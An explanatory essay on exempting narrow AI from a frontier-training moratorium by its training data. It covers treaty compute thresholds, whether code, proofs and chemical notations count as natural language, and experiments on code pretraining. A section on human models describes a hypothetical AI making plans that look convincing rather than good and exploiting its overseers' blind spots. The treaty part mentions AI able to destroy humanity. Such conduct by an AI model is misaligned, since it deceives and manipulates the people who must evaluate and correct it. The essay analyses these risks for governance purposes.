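# Code, formal proofs and chemical notations in exemptions for narrow AI

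## Why an exemption for narrow AI might depend on training data

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a rule, usually imagined as a treaty, that stops companies and governments from building AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Proposals for a moratorium usually allow narrow AI systems, which do one job, such as steering a car or predicting the shape of a protein. The drafters therefore need a way to tell narrow systems from general ones, preferably before anyone builds them. One option is to look at the training data. The general-purpose models behind today's chatbots learned largely from human writing, so a treaty could exempt any model that never learned from human language.

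A novel is easy to classify as human language and a temperature log as something else, but formal notations are harder to place. These include computer programs, machine-checked proofs and the strings that chemists use for molecules. People write them, but explicit rules determine which strings are valid. Natural languages such as English and Mandarin grew up in human communities, and linguists have to infer their rules from how people use them. An exemption based on training data has to either count formal notations as human language or exclude them, and it isn't obvious which it should do.

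### How a training moratorium works

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

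Nobody knows how to measure the distance to such a system. The drafters say they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training. They limit computation instead because they can count it.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are often word fragments or single symbols, and training adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns general patterns from an enormous dataset. Post-training is everything after that, such as fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Engineers count the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP),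 which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

By a common rule of thumb, a pretraining run uses six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with one billion parameters would therefore need about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach 10²² FLOP. The estimate is the same whether the tokens come from novels or protein sequences.

The draft attaches its rules to that count:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
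|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) | Free of any report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs a report in advance, plus written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Illegal |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP (the Strict Post-training Threshold) | Illegal |

The ceiling is deliberately low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would permit. Scher and colleagues want a buffer because algorithms keep improving, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. The lower threshold is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

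The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can limit how much people improve them, so the draft classes any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and caps it at 10²³ FLOP.

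### Exemption by activity

A FLOP limit applies to both narrow and general systems. The draft permits and even encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnostics, but that permission concerns which methods people may study. A drug-discovery team whose model needed 2×10²⁴ FLOP would still exceed the limit.

Article IV(4) allows the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert agency, to authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's Director-General deems safe. The agency may let a training run exceed the Strict Threshold under its supervision, or it may presume approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China can each veto a carveout.

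The clause lists exempt purposes and lets an official decide what else qualifies. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version from May 2026, says the clause covers specialised runs, for example for "narrow safety or medical purposes", but doesn't define "narrow". An undated variant of the clause, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's Executive Council for each carve-out, but is no more specific about what qualifies.

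Discretion lets officials respond to techniques that a rule's drafters didn't foresee and refuse applications that satisfy the letter of the rule but defeat its point. But a purpose describes how someone intends to use a system. "Medical technology" could describe a model that analyzes retinal scans or a general chatbot, trained on most of the public internet, that its owner plans to sell to hospitals. An inspector would need to know more than the purpose to tell them apart.

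An inspector who can see the training data has a much better chance, and the MIRI draft already provides for this access. Under Article IV(2)(a), the advance report on any run above 10²² FLOP must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The agency's staff examine the data under supervision, on site or through a secure channel, with logs to guard against leaks of medical records or trade secrets. If they don't get sufficient access, the agency may refuse the run. The *Article IV* variant is a little weaker because the report need only contain the code and the FLOP estimate, but it also gives inspectors supervised access to all the data.

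An exemption could depend on the kind of data a model learns from. Such a data test would need no new reporting duty, because inspectors would have the files before the training run began. This is an advantage over a capability test, which cannot be done until the model exists.

A workable test based on training data would have to cover a model's whole history, including pretraining. Otherwise, if a laboratory took an old open chatbot and trained it further only on molecules, every file in the new run's report might pass the test, even though the underlying model was trained on web text years earlier. Reinforcement learning also makes the test hard to apply, because much of its data consists of the model's own attempts, which don't exist until the run is under way.

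### Yudkowsky's exception for biology

The idea of exempting a model partly because of what its training data excludes goes back at least to March 2023, when TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and later a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The article called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky added that if he could write the law freely, he might make one exception, for AIs that would work only on problems in biology and biotechnology, were "not trained on text from the internet" and stayed below the level at which they start to talk or plan.

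That sentence sets three conditions, and a model would have to meet all of them: its purpose must be biology, its training data must exclude internet text, and it must not be able to talk or plan. The data condition was never meant to be enough on its own. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would drop the exception at once if it complicated matters at all. The exception is better read as an aside about what a tolerable exemption might look like than as a worked-out proposal.

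"Text from the internet" would not last long as legal language, because it describes where the data came from, which is a poor guide to what they contain. A protein database downloaded as a text file from a public server would count, while a scanned library of printed novels would not. Read literally, the condition could exempt a model trained on novels and exclude the biology model that Yudkowsky had in mind. He presumably meant human writing, which is full of people talking and planning. A usable clause would have to say so, and its drafters would then have to decide whether code counts.

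### Why human text is the worry

The passage gives no argument for its data condition. Kumar and Garrabrant had already given one in *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on designing advanced AI that doesn't learn to model people. They use "human model" to mean whatever a system has learned about what people want or approve of, or how people think.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking the system's work. For example, engineers might test an AI that designs a transit network for a new city by running it on invented city data and looking over its plans. If the system has learned about traffic but nothing about people, a convincing plan is decent evidence of a good plan. The evidence is weaker if the system has also learned what people find convincing, because a plan that looks good may have been easier to produce than one that is good. They compare this with a student who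 prepares from past exam papers, where the higher the score, the less the examiner can infer from it about how well the student understands the subject.

The essay also warns about manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can work out which mistakes they tend to make and which loopholes they will miss, and the essay describes human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". A bug in such a system could therefore do more harm than the same bug in a system that knows nothing about people. Because humans pursue goals, a system built to predict them is also slightly more likely, according to the essay, to end up with goal-pursuing parts of its own.

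*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) starts from the observation that people write with a purpose. A writer has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, and intends to communicate something that will serve those desires. The opening of a document thus limits what its author could plausibly believe and want, and a model that predicts the rest well has to account for those limits. For example, to predict the next paragraph of a letter from a tenant who wants a deposit back, it helps to represent what the tenant knows, what the landlord is likely to say, and which threats would work. A model makes predictions like this across a few trillion tokens, so it is understandable that people think human text teaches planning and persuasion, as well as many facts about people.

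This argument is about what good prediction requires, and it doesn't measure what a model learns from a particular dataset. Kumar and Garrabrant say their case isn't meant to be decisive. They also give the best objection to a clean data test, which is that even a task that seems unrelated to people leaks a little information about them. The transit problem exists because humans commute, and an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever designed it. They do expect large differences in degree, and think that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But if some information always leaks, the drafters of a treaty can't require that there be none, and have to specify how much to allow.

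However, a system that knows nothing about people is harder to use, because people have to specify exactly what they want from it. This would severely limit a general assistant, but it may hardly matter for a model that predicts protein structures, which is part of why narrow scientific AI is the natural candidate for this kind of exemption.

### Four specimens

The hard cases look like this. First, a few lines of Python, a widely used programming language:

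```python
def mean(values):
    # average of a list of numbers
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

This defines a procedure named `mean`, which adds up a list of numbers, divides the total by how many there are and returns the result. The line that starts with `#` is a comment for human readers, and the computer skips it.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its own language:

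```lean
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The top line is the claim that a plus b equals b plus a for any two natural numbers a and b. The proof comes after `:=` and here just cites a fact already in Lean's library. Lean would reject the proof if that fact didn't prove the claim.

SMILES writes a molecule as a line of characters:

```
CC(=O)O
```

This is acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. Each C is a carbon atom and each O an oxygen. Neighbouring letters stand for bonded atoms, the equals sign marks a double bond, and the brackets hold a side branch. So the second carbon has a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to the other. Hydrogen atoms don't appear, since a chemist can work out where they go.

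FASTA is a format for DNA, RNA and protein sequences:

```
>insulin A chain, Homo sapiens
GIVEQCCTSICSLYQLENYCN
```

The text after the `>` sign is a header, where the file's creator can write almost anything. Below it, each letter stands for one amino acid, such as G for glycine, I for isoleucine and V for valine. This chain of human insulin has 21 amino acids.

All four are text files that obey explicit rules, but they differ considerably in how much evidence of a person they contain. A programmer wrote the Python to get something done, and it has an English comment and English names. The Lean theorem also has an author with a goal, but it contains fewer words. The insulin sequence records a product of evolution, though somebody typed the header above it. The SMILES string contains no words.

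A drafter who wants to use a data test has to decide whether these notations count as natural language and how to treat the English inside them. The question isn't wholly new to lawyers, since some existing laws already draw lines by the kind of data or output involved. The drafter also has to know what a model learns from these notations, which requires experiments. A data test depends on the assumption that a model trained without human language won't learn what human language teaches. That assumption could fail because of transfer, the improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another kind of data.

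Whether training data counts as natural language is a separate question from whether it gives a model general capabilities. A court could reasonably hold that Python is not a natural language, yet a model trained on enough Python could become a capable general reasoner. It might also become good at writing the software that trains other AI systems, and Scher and colleagues specifically want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. Conversely, a FASTA file with ordinary English in its header might fail a strict test that excludes natural language, yet teach a model almost nothing about people.

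## Whether formal notations are natural language, and how much of it they contain

Standards bodies have already defined some of the terms a treaty would need. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024), in its vocabulary of terminology (ISO 1087), defines a natural language as one that a community of people actively uses, or once did, and whose rules are "mainly deduced from usage". Electropedia's *programming language* (2019), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, describes an artificial language for expressing computer programs, with a specified set of characters and words and its own syntax and semantics. The two bodies' shared vocabulary of information technology defines a programming language only as an "artificial language for expressing programs", according to Esolang's *Programming language*, a wiki page.

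Python is not a natural language under these definitions, but only one part of the ISO wording excludes it. A very large community uses Python every day, but it doesn't qualify because its rules come from a published specification, so nobody has to work them out from how programmers use it.

The definitions also leave gaps. SMILES and FASTA files don't express programs, so a treaty clause about "programming languages" wouldn't cover them. ISO's *Language coding, a framework for language varieties* covers human languages, including sign languages, and expressly excludes artificial means of communicating with or between machines. That exclusion fits Python reasonably well, although programmers also read each other's code, but it fits a protein sequence badly because a protein isn't a means of communication.

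A treaty that borrows a definition from a standard should also name the edition. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology, has assigned a working group to revise the vocabulary that contains the short definition of a programming language.

### Four tests

People tend to distinguish natural from artificial languages by one of four criteria: where the language came from, whether someone has written down its rules, how ambiguous it is, and how much it can express. The comparison below applies each criterion to Python, Lean, SMILES and FASTA.

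| | Origin | Rules | Ambiguity | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Designed | Published grammar, which the interpreter enforces | None for the computer | Any computation |
| Lean | Designed | Explicit, though users can add notation | None for the checker | Mathematical claims, proofs and programs |
| SMILES | Designed | Explicit | A string can leave a molecule's handedness open | Molecular structures |
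| FASTA | Designed format for sequences that mostly evolved | A list of permitted letters, under a header with free text | Some letters stand for an unknown base or amino acid | The order of bases or amino acids |

None of the four is a natural language by any of these tests. But the tests give different results for other material, and each has a loophole.

Encyclopedias tend to distinguish artificial languages from natural ones by origin. Infoplease's *international language* defines an artificial language as one that people constructed and that did not develop in a speech community. Esperanto, which Ludwik Zamenhof published in 1887, is therefore artificial. But an Esperanto novel can depict people scheming just as an English one can, and a model could learn the same things from it. An exemption for everything except languages of natural origin would cover that novel.

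The test of explicit rules is attractive to an inspector because a computer can run it. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, describe a 3.1-terabyte collection of source code from GitHub, the largest site where programmers share their work. They ran 10,000 of its Python files through Python's compiler, and only 0.7% failed because of syntax errors. No program could check 10,000 pages of English in the same way, because competent speakers disagree about borderline sentences. The test's weakness is that Python's grammar lets a programmer write anything after a `#` sign, so a file containing an entire English novel as comments would still compile.

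Ambiguity is a less reliable sign of natural language than it seems. In a FASTA file, the letters ACGT can represent a stretch of DNA or a chain of four amino acids, and the letters alone don't determine which. This ambiguity doesn't make FASTA any more like English. Logicians have also built fragments of English that have no ambiguity, and people can still use them to write about whatever they choose.

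The range of what a language can express is the criterion closest to the exemption's purpose, which is to keep out material about what people want and how they plan. Nobody can make a threat in SMILES, but Python is a less clear case. A programmer can make a promise in Python only by putting English in quotation marks, yet she can write a program that simulates an auction in which the bidders bluff. That program would contain a small theory of how people behave even if every word in it were gibberish.

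### Languages between English and logic

Controlled natural languages are designed to fall between natural languages and formal notations. Each is a restricted version of a human language with a fixed grammar and usually a fixed vocabulary. Aerospace companies write maintenance manuals in one so that mechanics who speak little English can follow them, and others are designed so that computers can read them.

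Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, collected 100 such versions of English and built a scheme for comparing them, called PENS after its four dimensions. Each dimension runs from 1 to 5:

- **Precision** is the degree to which the text alone fixes the meaning. At 1, most complex sentences need context before a reader can interpret them. At 5, each text has exactly one meaning, and a computer can derive it.
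- **Expressiveness** is the range of things the language can state. Kuhn grades the middle of the scale by logical features, such as negation and statements about all individuals. At 5 the language can convey anything that one person can tell another.
- **Naturalness** is how much the language looks like ordinary English to an English speaker. At 3, readers wouldn't accept the sentences as good English but can mostly understand them. At 4 the sentences are good English, though a long text sounds clumsy.
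- **Simplicity** depends on how many pages a complete description would need. One page earns a 5, and more than ten earns a 3. Nobody can completely describe a language that scores 1 or 2.

Kuhn's PENS scheme rates languages from 1 to 5 on precision (P), expressiveness (E), naturalness (N) and simplicity (S). English scores P1 E5 N5 S1. Propositional logic, which only joins or negates whole statements, has the opposite scores, P5 E1 N1 S5. Kuhn requires a controlled natural language to score at least 3 for naturalness.

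| Language | P | E | N | S | Placed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Kuhn |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Kuhn |
| Inform 7 | 4–5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Estimate |
| COBOL | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Kuhn |
| SQL | 5 | 2–3 | 2 | 3 | Estimate |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Kuhn |

The two estimates apply Kuhn's criteria to languages he didn't rate, and someone else might place them one class higher or lower. *Lexpresso* (2014), which describes another controlled English, is a precedent for such tentative ratings, as it gives that language a range on two of the dimensions.

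Attempto Controlled English looks like English, but software can translate its sentences into logical formulas without human help. One example is "Every continent that is not Antarctica contains at least 2 countries". COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, has statements like `ADD TAX TO PRICE GIVING TOTAL`. Some people call it a controlled natural language too, but Kuhn doesn't, because its sentence structure mostly isn't English, though its words are. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is similar. It is easy to guess what `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE balance < 0` does, but longer queries soon stop reading like sentences. Of the languages Kuhn rated, the closest is the Manchester OWL syntax, a notation for defining categories, at P5 E2 N2 S4.

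Inform 7 is the most awkward of these for a treaty. It is a system for writing interactive fiction, which is a kind of game that the player reads and answers in text. When it came out, Montfort (2006), in *Announcing*, reported that its code looks like English prose. The following is a working program:

```
The Kitchen is a room. The Cellar is below the Kitchen.
A rusty key is in the Cellar.
```

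Graham Nelson, who designed Inform, deliberately based it on natural language. Robison's *Programming Models for Interactive Fiction* reports his argument that an author of interactive fiction presumably knows natural language already. In a later conference talk, *narrascope iii* (2022), Nelson described Inform as a programming language based on natural language. So it satisfies the standard definition of a programming language and also appears to satisfy Kuhn's definition of a controlled natural language. A clause that exempts "programming languages" and excludes "natural language, including controlled versions" would both exempt and exclude the same Inform file.

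Proof languages have the same problem. Lean would probably score 1 or 2 for naturalness, because its statements are mostly symbols. But Kuhn's list of controlled natural languages includes ForTheL and Naproche, in which mathematicians write machine-readable proofs that look more like a textbook. Both score 5 for precision and 3 for expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. An exemption for "formal proofs" would cover both languages by default, even if nobody had decided to include them.

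Kuhn compared the 100 languages on every pair of dimensions and found one continuous cloud, so there is no natural gap on these scales where drafters could put the legal line. Precision and naturalness are negatively correlated (−0.67), but many languages score high on both. E2V, for instance, is fully formal, with 15 simple grammar rules and a precise logical meaning for every sentence, yet it can describe people's feelings for each other, as in "Every artist who employs a carpenter despises every beekeeper who admires him."

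ISO (2015) also has a specification for controlled natural languages, including a classification scheme, which a drafter who wanted to name them could start from. The safest choice is probably to count controlled natural languages as natural language, because they keep most of the meaning of ordinary sentences and a developer who is actually working on proteins has little use for them.

### The case that code resembles human language

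The definitions above concern how people set up a language. Code looks much more like English if we consider how people use it instead.

Hindle, Barr and colleagues argued in *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012) that most code, like most speech, is simple and repetitive, even though the language allows far more. They tested this with n-gram models, an old and very simple kind of language model that counts how often each token follows a given short run of tokens. With n = 4, the model predicts the next token from the three before it. After `for(i=0;i<10`, an experienced Java programmer would expect `;i++){`, and a model that had counted tokens in enough Java code would predict the same.

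The measure of success is cross-entropy, the model's average surprise per token:

H = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test document, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The result is in bits. A cross-entropy of 8 bits means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2⁸ = 256 equally likely tokens. With 2 bits it is choosing among four. (The number of equally likely choices is the perplexity.)

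Hindle and colleagues removed the comments from ten Java projects, trained language models on 90% of each project and tested them on the rest. They trained and tested models in the same way on 3.8 million tokens of English from two standard collections. For English, the cross-entropy was about 10 bits with single tokens and fell to just under 8 bits with longer runs. For Java, it fell in a similar pattern but was much lower, in some cases ending below 2 bits.

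Java's strict grammar does not fully explain why it is easy to predict. A model was trained on one Java project and tested on nine others. All ten projects use the same grammar, so if grammar explained everything, the model should have done equally well on each of them. Instead, each project was easiest to predict from its own code, because the model had learned local habits, such as a team's vocabulary and the order in which it calls certain procedures.

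This is good evidence that people leave traces in code that a statistical model can pick up, even without comments. It is weaker evidence that code is a kind of human language, because data can be predictable without being language. A thermostat log that repeats the same reading all night would be more predictable than either Java or English. The comparison also somewhat overstates how much more predictable code is than English, since the English came from a wide mix of books and other texts, while each Java model had to predict only one project. English about a single technical subject would have been more repetitive.

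### The case that people don't read it as language

Brain imaging points the other way. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, studied two brain networks. The language system, a set of regions mostly on the left side of the brain, responds when people understand sentences. The multiple demand system, spread over both sides, responds to many kinds of hard thinking, including logic, mathematics and holding things in memory.

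The locations of these networks vary from person to person, so the researchers located them in each participant, using a memory task for the multiple demand system and a reading task for the language system. While being scanned, 24 people who knew Python predicted the output of short programs and solved problems in English that required the same operations. The English problems served as a comparison because someone who reads a program that adds three numbers has to understand the code and also do the sum. Another 19 participants did a similar experiment with ScratchJr, a children's programming language that uses pictures.

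In both experiments the multiple demand system responded more strongly to code than to the matching English problems, while the language system responded more strongly to the English problems. The language system responded more to Python than to meaningless made-up words, but the researchers found no reliable difference between its responses to ScratchJr and to made-up words.

Ivanova and colleagues also replaced the English names in half of the Python problems with Japanese ones, which made the helpful names meaningless to the 18 participants who knew no Japanese. The language system's response didn't change. They found this somewhat surprising, and suggest that participants may not have engaged much with the names because they didn't need them to find the answer.

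*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* reports that, in 15 experienced programmers, the brain regions active during code reading were distinct from the language network. They overlapped with the regions for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics.

This would be a respectable scientific reason for a court to say that Python isn't a natural language, but it is less useful for a treaty about AI training. A person can ignore the names when solving a ten-line puzzle, but a language model has to predict every token in the file, including the names. After a variable called `landlord`, its predictions improve if it gives `tenant` and `rent` a higher probability of appearing nearby. A model can therefore learn from the English in a code file even if a human reader would skip it, so the amount of English matters.

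### How much English is in the files

Kocetkov and colleagues measured how much natural language Python code contains. In their 10,000 files, comments and docstrings, which are descriptions that programmers place at the start of a function or file, made up 18% of the volume. About a fifth of the files had fewer than 20 characters of such text. Among the files where a language-detection program could identify the language of this text, 94% were in English, although the program makes mistakes because docstrings often contain snippets of code.

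Comments are spread unevenly across files, which averages don't show. *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models* (2022) found that most files in two code collections were under 150 lines and had few comments, while a handful had more than a thousand comments each. Many of the comments in those few files were near copies of one another. An inspector who opened a few files at random could therefore misjudge how much natural language a collection contains.

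"Source code" can also include things that most people would call documents. The Stack's 30 languages include Markdown, a simple format in which programmers write instructions and project descriptions, and HTML, the format of web pages. Markdown accounts for 165 GB and HTML for 746 GB, together 29% of the whole collection. According to *StRuCom* (2025), which presents a dataset of Russian code comments, the second version of The Stack also draws on GitHub issues, where people discuss bugs and make requests, and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

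The Stack has 190.73 GB of Python, of which 18%, or about 34 GB, is comments and docstrings. Many files on GitHub are copies of others, and after Kocetkov and colleagues removed the near-duplicates, 80.38 GB of Python remained. If the share of comments and docstrings stayed the same, they make up 14.5 GB of that, or about 2.4 billion words at six characters a word, including spaces.

Hindle and colleagues trained their 2012 English model on 3.8 million tokens. The comments in this one "code-only" dataset, in one programming language, would be about 2.4 billion words, more than 600 times as much text. Even if a developer removed almost all of them, cutting their share of the dataset to 1%, about 35 times as much would remain. The 2012 model was a crude n-gram model, so this compares only quantities of text. The 2.4 billion words are also well under a thousandth of what a current chatbot learns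 from.

Python may not be typical. If the other programming languages in The Stack had the same share of comments, which is a guess, the collection would contain about 200 GB of comments, excluding near-duplicates, HTML and Markdown. People have already extracted such text to build another dataset, The Vault. According to *StRuCom*, they took 43 million pairs of code and English description from the first version of The Stack.

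Lean files can contain a lot of English too. Contributors to mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, write English explanations above definitions and at the top of files, and some developers of proof-writing models value such informal comments as training data. Lean marks comments with special symbols, so an inspector could measure their share with the same kind of tool that works for Python. Names are harder to deal with because, by convention, a theorem's name describes its content. For example, `lt_of_le_of_lt` is the theorem that a < c if a ≤ b and b < c. With the abbreviations spelled out, the name is close to a sentence ("less than, from less or equal and less than").

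The share of English in a FASTA file depends almost entirely on the length of the sequence. The header usually contains a database number, the name of the gene or protein, and the species. An 80-character header would make up 20% of the entry for a protein of 320 amino acids, but less than a millionth of the entry for a chromosome of 100 million bases. Under a threshold of, say, 1%, a database of proteins would fail and a database of genomes would pass, even though their headers contain the same kind of information.

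How much English a chemical dataset contains depends on which database columns a developer downloads. The SMILES column alone contains none. A full record may add common names, a description of what the substance does and warnings about handling it. Systematic names are harder to classify. "Propan-2-ol" follows explicit naming rules and encodes the molecule's structure, as its SMILES string `CC(O)C` does, but it uses word parts instead of symbols. A short description of how the substance affects patients is ordinary English, even in a chemical database.

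### What survives stripping

A developer could strip out the English before training, and some of it is easy to remove. A one-line script can delete every FASTA header. Code comments are almost as easy, because the tools Kocetkov and colleagues used to extract them can also delete them.

The `mean` function from the earlier Python specimen is 79 characters long without its indentation, of which the comment takes up 30. Without the comment it looks like this:

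```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

There are 49 characters left, and 22 of them belong to the two names that the programmer chose, `mean` and `values`. Anyone who knows English can still tell what the function is for. The results from Hindle and colleagues are a reminder that this is normal, since the project habits that their models picked up came from code without comments. The developer could go a step further and replace the names:

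```python
def f(x):
    return sum(x) / len(x)
```

The program still works, but renaming takes much more work than deleting comments. If other files use `mean`, the name has to change there too. The names `sum` and `len` are built into Python, so changing them would mean altering the language or defining substitutes in every file. Renaming is easier to verify in Lean, because a developer who renamed every theorem in a library consistently could run the checker again to confirm that all the proofs still hold.

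String constants, the pieces of text inside quotation marks that a program uses when it runs, are harder to deal with. They include error messages, form letters and lists of insults for a content filter to block. Deleting them can break the program, but if they are kept, a developer could store any amount of prose in them, since a string constant can be as long as a book. Some files also contain encoded data, as *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models* notes, and an inspector can't tell what that is by reading it.

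What a program does can also reflect somebody's view of how people behave, as with code that ranks profiles on a dating site, sets insurance prices or decides when to send a customer a reminder. Renaming everything to `x1` and `x2` makes that view harder to see, but the steps are all still there. Kumar and Garrabrant described this leak for tasks that seem unrelated to people, whereas these tasks involve people directly.

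Stripping can therefore greatly reduce the share of plain English in a code dataset, and an inspector can verify most of the stripping automatically. Experiments that train models on code with and without the comments can test whether it makes much difference to what they learn.

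## What models gain on general tasks from training on code

Companies that build general-purpose language models put code in the training data even when they aren't making a programming tool. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and 17% for its successor, Llama 3. Many developers believe that training on code makes a model better at reasoning, even about subjects unrelated to software.

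If training on code makes models better at general tasks, code is a weak point in a test that exempts narrow AI based on its training data. The belief that it does rested mostly on impressions for a while, but several groups have tested it since 2023.

### Adding code and replacing text

If a model trained on text and code does better than one trained only on text, it may have learned something from the code, or it may just have trained on more data. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, dealt with this problem by running the comparison in two ways.

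In their substitutive design, which they call "competitive", every model is trained on 132 billion tokens and code replaces text. A model with 50% code is trained on 66 billion tokens of each. This holds the computation fixed, but if the model gets worse at something, the cause could be the missing text.

In the additive design, every model reads the same 132 billion tokens of text, and the code comes on top. If m is the share of code, the total is

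N_total = N_text / (1 − m)

In Petty and colleagues' experiments, a model whose training data is 25% code trains on 176 billion tokens, and one with 50% code trains on 264 billion. Because adding code increases the total amount of training, they also trained text-only models on the same totals.

The substitutive design suits a company deciding how to spend a fixed budget. The additive design better suits a treaty drafter, who wants to know what code contributes, although its models are still trained on plenty of English.

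### Comparisons between models that differ in other ways

The early evidence came from neither design. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on about 100 GB of text and 50 GB of Python. They compared it with two existing text-only models from the Chinese PanGu family, one of the same size and one five times larger. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

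| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text only, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese judicial exam | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Questions about code | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

The model trained on code beat the text-only model of the same size on every test, and beat the larger one on every test except logic. But most of the margins are small. The logic scores are consistent with 9 right answers out of 22 for the code model, 8 for the text-only model of the same size and 10 for the larger one, so the code model may differ from each by a single question.

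The comparison was also unfair because the models differed in more than their exposure to code. Petty and colleagues calculate that the code model was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion, and they note differences in the models' internal design and training settings. The models divided text into tokens differently, with a vocabulary of 130,044 tokens for the code model and 40,000 for the others. Any of these differences could produce a gap of one or two points.

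Ma and colleagues also added code later, when they fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. The smaller text-only model then got better at logic and law but worse at science and analogies. They concluded that code is more useful in pretraining. This is plausible, but the conclusion relies partly on the unmatched comparison.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim et al., 2024) studies one skill, keeping track of what happens to things in a text. A typical problem describes what is in several boxes, moves some objects around and asks what one of the boxes now contains. Training on code might help with this because, after `x = 3` and `x = x + 1`, a model has to work out that `x` is 4 before it can predict what the program prints.

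They compared general models with versions trained further on large amounts of code. For Llama 2 with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, and for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the code version did consistently better whenever something had changed the box in question. The gains were minor for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for an 8-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. On all but the simplest problems, neither version of these smaller models did better than a random baseline.

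Within the Llama 2 family, only the larger models clearly benefited. But Petty and colleagues point out that developers make the code version in such pairs by training the general version further, so it has had more training overall. Llama 2 had also already been trained on some code, so the comparison is between less code and more.

### Experiments that hold the amount of data fixed

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) studied what developers should do when they run out of text to train on. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replacing some of the text with Python code from The Stack, and tested them on 19 language tasks.

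Python could replace up to half of the text without lowering the average score. Beyond that, performance fell quickly. As soon as the researchers added any code, scores rose sharply on bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles, and on WebNLG, in which a model turns structured facts into sentences. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that code may teach a model to keep track of a changing situation over a long text, which fits the later results on boxes.

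The researchers also tried filling the gap by repeating the remaining text instead of adding Python, and that worked too, even when the model read a quarter of the text about four times. Models of this size could apparently do without much of the fresh text, as long as code or repeated text took its place. The Python result therefore doesn't show that 42 billion tokens of Python taught the models as much English as 42 billion tokens of English would have.

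Aryabumi and colleagues found larger gains. They removed GitHub and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, from their text collection so that the text-only model's training data would contain as little code as possible. They trained models with 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters on several schedules. They trained the text-only model on 400 billion tokens of text, another on 400 billion tokens of text and code in equal parts, and a third on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of text, with 10% code mixed in to make the switch less abrupt.

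On 11 tests of reasoning in English, the smaller model trained on the equal mixture scored 3.2% higher than the text-only model. The model trained on code first scored 8.8% higher, and one trained on the equal mixture and then on text scored 8.2% higher. These are relative gains, so if the text-only model had averaged 50%, the code-first model would have averaged about 54%. Code seems to help more when it comes early and text comes last. The other experiments didn't test this because they shuffled all the training data together.

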